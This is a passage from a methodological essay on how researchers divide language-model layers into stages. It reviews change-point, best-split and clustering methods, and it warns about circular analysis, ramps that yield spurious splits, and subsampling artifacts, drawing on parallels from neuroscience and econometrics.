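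In Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, no layer passed the threshold on three of the four datasets, and the authors conclude that the model has no idle layers on those tasks. But the rule also uses the end of the idle stretch to mark the start of textualization, so without an idle stretch that boundary is undefined. The authors still place it after layer 26.

They drew the first boundary by looking for a bend. They gave the model the same question in two languages and measured the cosine similarity $g_\ell$ between the two resulting activations at each layer. The boundary is the first place where the second difference changes sign:

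$$\Delta^2 g_\ell = g_{\ell+1} - 2g_\ell + g_{\ell-1}$$

For logic puzzles in English and Chinese, the similarities at the first four layers of Llama-3-8B were 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. The second difference changes sign between layer 2 (+0.047) and layer 3 (−0.078), so the first two layers count as conceptualization. This rule needs no threshold, but any small fluctuation can trigger it. On the full curve the second difference changes sign 19 times, and the rule uses the first change. In the rule's favour, Shao and colleagues found the same boundary in Llama for the vast majority of tasks and languages.

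The division was useful for its purpose. On the logic puzzles, training only the active reasoning layers gave Llama 57.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.1 per cent for training every layer and between 37 and 48 per cent for training one of the other groups. On school mathematics problems, training only the first two layers worked best, at 74.0 per cent against 67.8 per cent for training every layer. But these comparisons cover only the groups already drawn, so they don't show that layers 3 to 20 are a better choice than, say, layers 5 to 24.

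A more stable way to find a bend uses the shape of the whole curve. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a matrix for each layer that helps translate the residual stream into the model's final prediction. They then measured how much the directions on which this matrix acts most strongly change from one layer to the next. Plotted against depth, their similarity score rises, flattens and falls. The authors split the curve at its midpoint and looked for one bend in each half. In its basic form, the method draws a straight line, or chord, between the ends of a stretch of curve and picks the layer where the curve is furthest from it:

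$$b = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\lvert s_\ell - c_\ell\rvert$$

where $c_\ell$ is the height of the chord at layer $\ell$. One noisy layer matters less here than it does for a sign change. But the researcher has to decide how much to smooth the curve first, and splitting it at the midpoint guarantees exactly three phases with one boundary in each half. Lombardo and colleagues defend that number by showing that simple single-peaked curves fit their profiles well. The boundaries moved by one to three layers when they changed how many directions they kept, so they took the most common answer from three settings. Across eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, the phases covered on average 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the depth.

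A similarity grid can also yield a profile. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a study of how to speed up text generation, treats each layer's row of the CKA grid as a list of numbers and measures how far apart neighbouring rows are:

$$\delta_\ell = \lVert M_{\ell+1,:} - M_{\ell,:} \rVert_2$$

Here $M$ is the grid, and large peaks in $\delta_\ell$ mark boundaries. This locates the changes exactly, but someone still has to decide how large a peak must be to count as a boundary.

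### The best single split

A researcher who expects exactly two parts can try every possible boundary and keep the best. The usual criterion fits one flat level to each side of the boundary and minimises the squared distances from those levels:

$$\hat t = \arg\min_t \left[\sum_{\ell \le t} (y_\ell - \bar y_{\le t})^2 + \sum_{\ell > t} (y_\ell - \bar y_{>t})^2\right]$$

where $y_\ell$ is the profile at layer $\ell$, and $\bar y_{\le t}$ and $\bar y_{>t}$ are its averages on the two sides. The rule needs no threshold and considers every location equally. The researcher still chooses the measurement and the minimum size of a part, and has to believe that a step is a sensible description of the curve, because the rule returns a boundary even for a straight line.

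Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, applied it to three Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one keyword. For example, a record lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and the prompt asks for either the glyph or the fruit. At each layer they patched the keyword's activations from one run into the other and recorded how often the answer switched:

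$$\text{FlipRate}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{patched answer}_n = \text{answer to the other prompt}_n\big]$$

The flip rate is high in the early layers and then drops towards zero. The drop is located by fitting a step with at least two layers on each side, and the last layer before it is called the onset of instruction following. The onset varies between tasks and models but stays at a similar depth when a task has two steps instead of one. In a control, patching words that were the same in both prompts never changed the answer.

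The rule works well here because the curves look like steps and come from interventions rather than similarities. The drop shows that later layers no longer need the instruction from the keyword's position. Patching the last token of the prompt begins to change answers only after the onset, so the information has apparently moved to that token. The authors interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out, but the same drop would occur if the model had only copied the instruction to a new position and had not yet acted on it.

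Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, used a best-split search to support a boundary they had set by convention. They trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen3 models and picked out features that are more active when a model reasons step by step than when it answers directly. The activity of the top five features is low through most of the network and rises sharply towards the end. The $\ell_2$ norm (length) of the residual stream vector follows a similar curve. They set the boundary at 75 per cent of depth "for convenience", to divide both curves at the same place. They then ran the search and pooled the results over several model sizes, which put the transition in roughly the last quarter of the layers. The 75 per cent boundary is therefore a round number close to a pooled estimate, and the true transition in any one model could be several layers away.

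Their search maximises the difference between the average before the split and the average after it. They describe this as equivalent to minimising the variation within each side, but the two criteria differ when the sides have different lengths. For a curve with $n$ layers split after layer $t$,

$$\text{variation within sides} = \text{total variation} - \frac{t(n-t)}{n}\,(\bar y_{\le t} - \bar y_{>t})^2$$

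The factor $t(n-t)/n$ is largest in the middle and small near the ends, so the least-squares rule gives less weight to splits that leave only a layer or two on one side. The difference in averages has no such weighting. On the English–Chinese curve of Shao and colleagues, least squares puts the boundary after layer 30, but the largest difference in averages comes after layer 31, which leaves the final layer on its own. Neither rule gives the boundary after layer 2 that Shao and colleagues found from the first bend.

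### Change-point detection with a penalty

Fitting more levels always makes a curve fit at least as well, so a rule that also chooses the number of parts needs some reason to stop. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name of change-point detection. In Truong, Oudre and Vayatis's *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018), the general form is to minimise a sum of costs plus a penalty. With a fixed charge $\beta$ per boundary it becomes

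$$\min_{K,\;t_1<\dots<t_K}\;\sum_{k=0}^{K} c\big(y_{t_k+1},\dots,y_{t_{k+1}}\big) + \beta K$$

where $K$ is the number of boundaries, $t_0 = 0$ and $t_{K+1} = n$, and $c$ measures how uneven a segment is. With squared distances from the segment's average as the cost and $K$ fixed at 1, this is the best single split again. Other costs look for changes in slope or spread. The advantage over a forced split is that $K$ can be zero. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses this possibility on curves that follow a model through training. Where the method found no change, the researchers reported that two kinds of sentence had been "always together" or "always apart".

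Choosing the penalty $\beta$ replaces choosing how many parts to draw. Truong and colleagues warn that a small penalty produces boundaries out of noise, while a large one keeps only the biggest changes or none. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for breaks in a measure of agents' writing over time. The number of breaks fell from 22 to 12 and then to 5 as the penalty tripled.

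The 32 similarities that Shao and colleagues list for English and Chinese show what this means for layers. The best fits with squared-error costs are:

| Boundaries | Best positions | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.355 |
| 1 | After layer 30 | 0.144 |
| 2 | After layers 2 and 30 | 0.089 |
| 3 | After layers 2, 26 and 30 | 0.034 |

With two boundaries, the fit exactly recovers the outer edges of the paper's reasoning stage, even though the later edge originally came from a different measurement. This supports both locations. The number of stages is less certain. The first boundary reduces the error by about 0.21, and the second and third by about 0.055 each. A penalty above 0.21 per boundary therefore gives no boundaries, one between 0.06 and 0.21 gives one, and one noticeably below 0.055 gives at least three. Only a very narrow range of penalties near 0.055 gives two boundaries,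 and so three stages.

Standard formulas for the penalty don't resolve this. One is $\beta = 2\hat\sigma^2 \ln n$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the noise. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), an ecology study, tests this formula in simulations and suggests estimating the noise from the typical difference between neighbouring points. For the curve above, that gives a penalty of about 0.001, which would cut the 32 layers into at least six parts. The formula assumes flat levels with noise around them, but these similarities are averages over 1,000 repetitions, and most of the small differences between layers are probably real drift.

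The ecologists also found that a related criterion, the Bayesian information criterion, rarely detected too many changes but often missed real ones in short series, so a failure to detect a change was not good evidence that there was none. Layer profiles are short too. Claude's has 25 points, and few open models have profiles with more than a hundred.

### Clustering layers

The previous methods mostly use one number per layer. Clustering uses the similarity of every pair of layers, so it compares layer 6 with layer 12 as well as with layer 7.

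Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, clustered the layers of vision transformers, which process images. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's activation at one layer and the same token's activation at another. They then cut the model into a fixed number of contiguous blocks so that similarity was high within blocks and low between them. They set this up as a weighted max-cut problem, which in its standard form is

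$$\max_{\text{blocks}}\;\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in different blocks}\,\big]$$

where $w_{ij}$ is larger the less alike layers $i$ and $j$ are. Because the blocks must be contiguous, a computer can find the best answer without trying every combination. But the authors choose the number of blocks, and they show the same model cut into both two and three. The weights matter too. In this plain form the objective leans towards blocks of equal size, because equal blocks have the most pairs of layers on opposite sides of a cut.

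Because similar representations needn't mean similar computations, Jacobs and colleagues tested their blocks by training a smaller model that replaces each block with a single layer applied repeatedly. Its accuracy was often more than one standard deviation above that of models built from random partitions. In another vision transformer, DINOv2-B, replacing a layer with another from the same block preserved accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different block made the model collapse. This is much better evidence for distinct components than a similarity grid alone. However, layers in different blocks are also further apart on average, which could explain part of the difference. The most informative comparison is between replacing a layer with its neighbour across a block boundary and replacing it with a neighbour in the same block.

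Requiring contiguous blocks guarantees a set of bands. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a study of how to compress language models, drops this requirement. It uses spectral clustering, which treats the layers as points linked by their similarities and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. A group can then include layers 5 and 9 without layer 7. The number of groups is $K = \text{round}(L/r)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $r$ is how many times smaller the researchers want the model to be. Compressing 32 layers by a factor of four therefore gives eight groups, whatever the similarities are. Setting the number this way is reasonable for compression, but it doesn't measure how many components the model has.

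The same approach works for neurons if the weights between them are used as similarities. Researchers can then compare the clusters with those found in a network with shuffled weights.

### Where the divisions conflict

The main divisions of language models above used these measurements:

| Study | Models | Parts | Boundaries | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | 4 | Early layers (no number), about 50%, about 85–90% | Local attention, logit-lens distance, prediction and suppression neurons |
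| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 | 2 | 75% | Activity of reasoning features, length of the residual stream |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 3, or 4 with idle layers | After layers 2, 20–22 and 30 of 32 | Similarity between languages and between neighbouring layers |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 3, or 4 on one dataset | After layers 3 and 26 of 28, plus 24 on one dataset | Same as above |
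| Pola and Balasubramanian | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2 | One onset layer per task and model | Answers that switch after patching |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo2 | 3 | About 20% and 79% | Change in the directions that carry the prediction |
| *Trajectory Geometry* | Three models, including GPT-2 | 3 | 25% and 75% | Layer-by-layer cosine similarity |

Most of the differences in position are not contradictions, because the boundaries mark different changes. Prediction neurons can appear halfway through a model while its reasoning features become active three quarters of the way through. In Llama models, the onset layer depends on whether later layers still need the keyword's activations, while the end of conceptualization depends on whether English and Chinese produce similar activations. These two boundaries could fall at different layers without either study being wrong, even though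 both sound like the point where the model has understood the question.

A more substantial disagreement is about whether boundaries stay at the same relative depth. If a boundary stays at 75 per cent, the last part grows with the model. Lombardo and colleagues found that their last phase has a nearly constant number of layers, and that most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase. A last phase of eight layers would be a quarter of a 32-layer model but only an eighth of a 64-layer one. They measured something different, so their result doesn't refute the Qwen3 boundary, but it is a reason to estimate the boundary separately for each model size instead of pooling the sizes.

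The two accounts conflict most clearly over where reasoning happens. If the 75 per cent boundary carried over to Llama-3-8B, reasoning would be concentrated in layers 25 to 32. Shao and colleagues classify layers 25 to 30 of that model as idle and the last two as textualization, so the two accounts would share no reasoning layers. The measurements are easier to reconcile than the labels. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, and length is one of the two quantities that rise in Qwen3's late layers. If six consecutive layers each lengthened the residual stream by 20 per cent without changing its direction, its length would roughly triple, but all six layers would still count as idle under the 0.94 threshold. Shao and colleagues also took activations just before the model wrote its first word, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over the reasoning as the model wrote it out.

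Both labels have some experimental support. Zhang and colleagues shrank the longest activations in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B to a tenth of their length, which hurt its reasoning far more than doing the same to randomly chosen tokens. This shows that those tokens matter in those layers, but showing that reasoning is concentrated late would require the same test on earlier layers. Shao and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of one group of layers at a time and found that Llama lost more accuracy when they did this to the active layers than to the idle ones. But the active group contained 18 to 20 layers and the idle group only 8 to 10. A fairer test would separately disturb layers 25 to 30 and an equally long run of active layers in the same model while it writes out its reasoning. If the late layers are idle, disturbing them should do much less damage.

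## What goes wrong when the data choose the boundary

A rule such as the best single split returns a boundary for any curve, even one without a boundary. The researcher gets a layer number, two groups of layers and a difference between the groups, and these can look just as convincing when no boundary exists. Neuroscientists had the same problem long before anyone divided a language model into bands of layers, and they worked out in some detail how it happens.

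### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers can't discuss every voxel, so they select a region of interest to study closely. They have often selected the voxels that responded more strongly to stimulus A than to stimulus B, then used the same scans to report how much more strongly those voxels responded to A.

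In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues describe double dipping, or circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to select voxels and to measure the effect in them. Every measurement mixes a real effect with noise. If researchers select voxels with high values, they will include some whose noise happened to be high, and the same noise then inflates the result. The problem doesn't arise if the selection could not influence the result when there is no real effect, for instance when researchers outline a region by anatomy alone. Of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42 per cent contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14 per cent gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and his colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the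 distorted result.

They used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and made one of two judgements about them to show how large the distortion can be. They selected voxels using all the scans, then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the judgement with over 90 per cent accuracy, and did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the judgement, but for the type of object it fell only to about 75 per cent, still above chance.

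Their other demonstration is closer to drawing a boundary. They simulated a block of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They then located the block by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels searched. The map found the block, but noise had pushed some voxels at the edge in and others out. Within this outline, A seemed significantly stronger than B in 20 of 100 simulations, where a sound test would give about five. Kriegeskorte and colleagues say that such a map confirms that there is a blob of activity somewhere, but that its exact outline is only a proposal. Similarly, a layer profile might confirm that something changes with depth, while the exact layer where it changes is still only a proposal.

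Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked how so many studies had found correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Both measurements are so noisy that even a perfect underlying relationship should produce an observed correlation of only about 0.74. They wrote to the researchers behind 55 papers, and 53 replied. In 28 of these studies, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

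To show the problem, Vul and his colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks. They kept the stocks most strongly related to the temperature and got a correlation of −0.87, which would be no use to an investor.

Some neuroscientists objected. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and said it came down to points their field already knew, such as the need to correct for multiple tests. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Both replies dispute the diagnosis or its scope, but neither gives a reason to trust the size of an effect measured on the same data used to select it.

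The closest precedent for a band of layers is a time window in a brain recording, since both are stretches of a single axis. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) quotes an early study that reported choosing its time windows "after inspection of difference waves", and commends the disclosure. It argues that researchers more often alternate between looking at the data and analysing them for so many months that they forget which came first.

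According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019), circular analysis most commonly happens when researchers divide or reduce a dataset by a criterion they chose after seeing the data. In the paper's example, a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, but when the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Noise alone would produce this, because a neuron that had a low reading by chance will tend to have a higher one next time.

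Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a different kind of circularity, in which researchers present a consequence of existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimates that it affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. Claude's late boundary may be circular in the same way, because the J-lens must become a next-token readout near the end of any transformer.

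### Choices that readers never see

A researcher can also analyze the data in several ways and report only the version that worked. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call the choices involved researcher degrees of freedom. In one of their experiments, students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who listened to another song. The students and the calculations were real, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper first reports this result without the choices that produced it, then discloses them to show how such choices can produce a false finding.

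They then simulated experiments on random data, in which a test at the 5 per cent level should give 5 per cent false positives:

| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to report | 12.6% |
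| All four | 60.7% |

Each choice does little harm on its own, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect in random data. Simmons and colleagues explain this without blaming dishonesty. The right choice is often unclear, and researchers who hope for a result tend to find good reasons for the choice that produces it.

Someone who draws a layer boundary has similar choices: which quantity to plot, whether to run more prompts, whether to rescale the activations, and whether to leave out the first and last layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of what an unrestricted search over layers can find. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that, under the standard analysis of the time, seemed to show a response to photographs of people.) The researchers fed 300 film reviews to a language model with random weights,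 which cannot have learned anything about sentiment. They tested many directions in the activations at each layer and found several that correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. They note that a standard correction for the number of tests would remove these findings, and add that the risk of a false discovery grows with the number and complexity of the explanations that researchers are willing to consider.

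### A straight ramp has a best split

False boundaries can appear even in data without noise. Suppose a quantity $y$ rises by the same amount at every layer. Let $y = x$, where $x$ is depth, measured from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The variance of $y$ is then 1/12.

Now split the ramp at depth $t$. The average is $t/2$ before the split and $(1+t)/2$ after it, so the two averages differ by 1/2 wherever the split falls. The variance that a two-part division explains is the product of the two shares of the depth and the squared difference between the averages. As a fraction of the total, this is

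$$R^2(t) = \frac{t(1-t)\cdot(1/2)^2}{1/12} = 3t(1-t)$$

which is largest at $t = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. The best split of a curve with no boundary therefore falls exactly in the middle and explains three quarters of the variance.

More parts explain even more. If the parts have widths $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that add up to 1, the variance inside part $i$ is $w_i^2/12$, and that part covers a share $w_i$ of the depth. The unexplained fraction is

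$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot w_i^2/12}{1/12} = \sum_i w_i^3$$

This sum is smallest when every part has width $1/k$. It then equals $k \cdot (1/k)^3 = 1/k^2$, so the best division explains

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

A ramp has no stages, yet dividing it into three equal bands explains 89 per cent of its variance, and four bands explain 94 per cent. A good fit to three stages is therefore weak evidence that a model has three stages.

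Significance tests don't help here. In a 32-layer model with a perfect ramp, an ordinary t-test comparing layers 1 to 16 with layers 17 to 32 gives a t of 9.5, with a p-value below one in a billion. This shows that the later layers have higher values, but not that something happens at layer 16. Any split between 40 and 60 per cent of the depth would explain at least 72 per cent of the variance, so the rule that chose the middle barely favours it over nearby splits.

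A rule that maximises the difference between the two averages, like the one used for the Qwen3 models, behaves differently on a ramp. Every split gives the same difference, so noise determines where the boundary falls. The boundary will tend to fall near one end, where one of the averages covers only a few layers and is less stable.

A smooth curve that rises slowly at first and then faster can also have its best split away from the middle, so an off-centre boundary isn't proof of a real step. For $y = x^2$, the best split is at 64 per cent of the depth and explains 77 per cent of the variance. For $y = x^4$, the best split is at 77 per cent of the depth.

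Unlike the errors in brain imaging, this one would also appear in a test on new data. If the model really does have a ramp, it will have the same ramp on fresh sentences, and the rule will return the same boundary. The ramp chiefly undermines the claim that one measurement has a discontinuity, but it also removes the support for any claim about distinct jobs that rests on that discontinuity. The result would be most misleading at the level of the architecture. If twenty models had straight ramps, the rule would put the boundary at a relative depth of 0.5 in all of them, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the architecture has a boundary there.

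However, a ramp doesn't prove that there is no boundary. Most layer profiles are averages over many prompts. If the change is sudden on every prompt but happens at a different layer each time, the average will rise gradually. A researcher who suspects this can plot the prompts separately.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose instead that the profile is flat apart from random noise. If a researcher fixes one boundary in advance and tests it at the 5 per cent level, the chance of a false alarm is one in 20. If the researcher plots 20 unrelated quantities, tests each of them and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is

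$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Trying every possible boundary in a single profile has a similar effect, but the same formula would overestimate it because the splits aren't independent. A 32-layer model has 31 possible splits, and moving the boundary by one layer switches only that layer to the other side.

Economists have the same problem when they look for a break in a time series without knowing its date. To test for a change of level, they usually divide the difference between the averages before and after the break by its standard error and square the result. For a boundary fixed in advance, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the researcher instead tries every split except those in the first and last 15 per cent of the series and keeps the largest value, the critical value rises to 8.68 (Andrews, 2003, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with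 Unknown Change Point*).

His 2003 table corrects one he published ten years earlier. The error affected only tests for a simultaneous change in eight parameters, so it doesn't affect a profile with a single level, but the new table also uses ten times as many simulations. Its values are still slightly too low, partly because a simulation checks only a finite grid of possible breaks and can miss a peak between them. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the critical value without simulation and got 8.86.

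Searching for the boundary raises the critical value of the t-statistic from 1.96 to 2.98. A researcher who searched a long series of pure noise and still used 1.96 would find a "significant" boundary about 40 per cent of the time. The rate would be somewhat lower for a profile with only a few dozen layers, because there are fewer splits to try.

The critical value is even higher when the search includes boundaries near the ends. The 15 per cent rule excludes a boundary at 92 per cent of the depth, like the one at the end of Claude's workspace. A search that leaves out only 5 per cent at each end could find it, but the critical value for that search is 9.90, according to Anatolyev and Kosenok.

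All these numbers are for noise that is independent from one layer to the next. Noise in a transformer usually isn't, because the residual stream carries it forward. Accumulated noise drifts up or down for several layers at a time, which looks much more like a change of level than independent noise does. The critical value should then be higher than any in the table.

Researchers who draw bands have an advantage over those who select voxels, because a connected region fits the noise less closely than a scattered set does, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues note. A 32-layer model has only 528 possible runs of adjacent layers but more than four billion possible subsets. If a researcher splits the layers of a pure-noise profile into those above and below the median, whether or not they are adjacent, the split explains nearly two thirds of the variance ($2/\pi$ for a long profile). A single boundary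 would rarely explain even a quarter.

For this reason, independent noise is rarely the best explanation of a smooth profile averaged over thousands of prompts. The perfect ramp's t of 9.5 corresponds to a test statistic of about 90, far above 9.90. Passing a properly corrected test therefore rules out a flat line with independent noise, but not a ramp.

Choosing a boundary from noisy data mainly undermines the claim that a discontinuity exists, along with estimates of its size and location. It can also lead to a false claim that the two sides do distinct jobs if researchers choose tasks or components after seeing which ones differ. A fluke in one model is unlikely to recur at the same depth in others, so the architecture-level claim is at risk only if researchers search each model separately and count any boundary in roughly the right region as a match.

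### Plotting every sixth layer

Many layer profiles leave out layers to save computing time. Suppose that a quantity is 0 up to layer 12, rises by one sixth at each of the next six layers, and stays at 1 from layer 18 onwards. A researcher plots every sixth layer. The result depends on where the series starts:

| Layers plotted | Values | Largest jump between neighbouring points |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 0, then up by 0.17 six times, then 1 | 0.17 |
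| 6, 12, 18, 24 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 7, 13, 19, 25 | 0, 0.17, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| 9, 15, 21, 27 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

If the plotted layers include 12 and 18, the gradual rise appears as a perfect step. Even in the least favourable case, half of the rise happens in a single jump, three times as large as any in the full profile. The plot is accurate, since the rise per layer is the same in every row, but readers can't tell from it whether the change is gradual or sudden, and they will tend to see a sudden one.

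Similarity grids have the same weakness. Layers in the middle of a transition resemble the layers on both sides, so including them blurs the corner where two blocks meet, and leaving them out gives the blocks sharper edges.

Of the four kinds of claim, subsampling mainly weakens the claim of a discontinuity. Claims about the order of events still hold, and claims about distinct jobs might too, because one kind of work can gradually replace another over several layers. Subsampling can also exaggerate the agreement between models. If researchers sample each model at the same 25 relative depths, every boundary has to fall in one of the same 24 gaps, so two boundaries that differ by up to 4 per cent of the depth could seem to coincide.

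A researcher who finds a jump between two sampled layers can go back and measure the layers in between, which takes little work compared with most experiments on large models.

### Experiments that stay inside the band

Once researchers have published a band, others tend to work within it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the J-lens to the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and treats layers 19 to 30 as "the band". At each of these layers, the researchers split the activation at the point of decision into a J-lens part, which the model could readily put into words, and a remainder. They swapped in one part at a time from a different run. Without a swap, the model's acceptance rate was 46.7 per cent. Swapping the J-lens part left it between 45 and 46.7 per cent, while swapping the remainder reduced it to zero. Swaps along random directions had no effect.

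This is good evidence that, within layers 19 to 30, the decision depended on the remainder and not on the J-lens part. It doesn't show that these layers form a unit, but the study doesn't require that they do. The analysis also can't show whether the same swap would have the same effect at layers 10 to 18. Those layers matter for comparing the result with Claude's workspace. By relative depth, L38 and L92 correspond to about layers 12 and 29 in a 32-layer model, so a band that starts at layer 19 omits about seven layers that the original division would include in the workspace.

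A result supports a boundary only if it would be less likely were the boundary wrong. Suppose a team claims that layers 12 to 29 hold a workspace, disables part of the residual stream in those layers, and finds that the model reasons badly. That result would be about as likely if the workspace occupied layers 8 to 25, or if every layer contributed equally, so it can't help anyone choose between the three accounts, however many times other teams reproduce it.

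The same applies to the limited capacity that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports within the workspace layers. The limit is a distinctive property of the workspace only if it is absent, or at least different, elsewhere.

Researchers who record brain activity with electrodes and magnetic sensors have long worked with preselected time windows. One drawback, according to *Mass-Univariate Hypothesis Testing on MEEG Data using Cross-Validation* (Kia, 2013), is that such an analysis will miss any unexpected effect outside the window. In a language model, the missed effect might have shown that the boundary was in the wrong place.

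Inheriting a band from earlier work doesn't change the evidence for the original discontinuity. It does undermine the claim that the band has a distinct function, because that claim requires a comparison with other layers, which nobody has measured. It also undermines the architecture-level claim when researchers use relative depth to carry the band over to a new model and test only those layers. After a few such papers, many experiments can seem to support the band, although none of them could have counted against it.

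### In defence of boundaries drawn after the fact

Researchers need not choose their boundaries before they look at the data. Nobody knew in advance where the J-lens readouts would become meaningful, and a team committed to dividing Claude into equal halves or thirds would have learned less from the same data. Kia recommends searching the whole recording, with a correction for the number of tests, when researchers have little idea where an effect will occur or when they want precise limits on where it starts and stops, as they do when drawing a boundary. However, a corrected search is less sensitive than a test of one window chosen in advance, so it will miss some weak effects.

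An exploratory boundary can make the next experiment more powerful. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the data that went into choosing a region as "used up", but they see this as a trade for a more specific hypothesis. The hypothesis that a change comes between layers 12 and 13 takes much less data to test than the vague hypothesis that something changes with depth, provided that the new data weren't used to choose the boundary.

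Some post-hoc boundaries are riskier than others. Selection distorts results only to the extent that noise or arbitrary choices could have changed the selection. In the 12-layer model where layers closely resembled others in their own group and hardly resembled those in the other group, there was only one plausible place to divide the network. Choosing that boundary after seeing the grid therefore introduced almost no distortion.

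A post-hoc boundary is harmless as a label. None of the four mechanisms can make "we call layers 1 to 12 the early layers" false, although readers may begin to mistake the label for a finding if other papers keep using it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues argue that selection distorts descriptions for the same reason that it invalidates tests, so calling a number "only descriptive", as authors sometimes do, does not protect it. If a researcher places the boundary where the gap between early and late layers is widest and then reports the width of the gap, the number will tend to be too large, with or without a p-value. The researcher can keep the label but still has to measure the gap again on other data.

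## Testing whether there is a boundary at all

A curve that rises steadily has the same best split on fresh prompts, so repeating the measurement can't show whether the split is a boundary. Researchers also need to compare a step with a specific explanation of the curve that has no boundary. If that explanation predicts new measurements at least as well as the step does, the curve doesn't support a boundary.

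### Choosing the rival

Most change-point tests use a constant mean as the null hypothesis, which is too easy to reject. *Testing for change in mean of heteroskedastic time series* (2011) proves that, with enough data, its test will detect a smooth transition as surely as a sudden break. *Gradual changes in functional time series* (2024) points out that the classical test doesn't make sense if the mean changes continuously, because there is no single value before the change to compare with a single value after it.

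Smooth change with depth is a realistic alternative to a boundary. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on a new task changes the representations at each layer. In four architecture families, the change was small in the early layers and grew towards the output.

The simplest smooth rival is a straight line. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, is often fairer because it can be flat at both ends:

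$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell - \ell_0)}}$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise and $\beta$ is its steepness. The curve takes about $4.39/\beta$ layers to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its full height. With a very large $\beta$ it becomes a step. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) fits this curve to probe accuracy in twelve language models and sets out rules for comparing it with a line and a step.

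Some profiles are flat at first, then start to climb without a jump, as several of Claude's do near L38. For these, *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) suggests asking instead where the curve departs from a benchmark by enough to matter in practice. A researcher could use the average of the first few layers as the benchmark, decide how large a rise would matter, and report the first layer where the rise exceeds that size. This method doesn't assume a jump, though the researcher still has to choose the size.

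### Fitting both to a twelve-layer model

Suppose a team measures how accurately a probe decodes sentiment at each layer of a 12-layer model. They fit their curves to the results from half of the prompts and keep the other half for testing. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
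| Fitting half | 60 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 63 | 68 | 77 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| Held-out half | 61 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 63 | 69 | 76 | 82 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84 |

The best split comes after layer 6 and explains 93 per cent of the variance, well above the 75 per cent that a straight ramp would give. To compare the step with its rivals, the team also needs a penalty for extra parameters. A common choice is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

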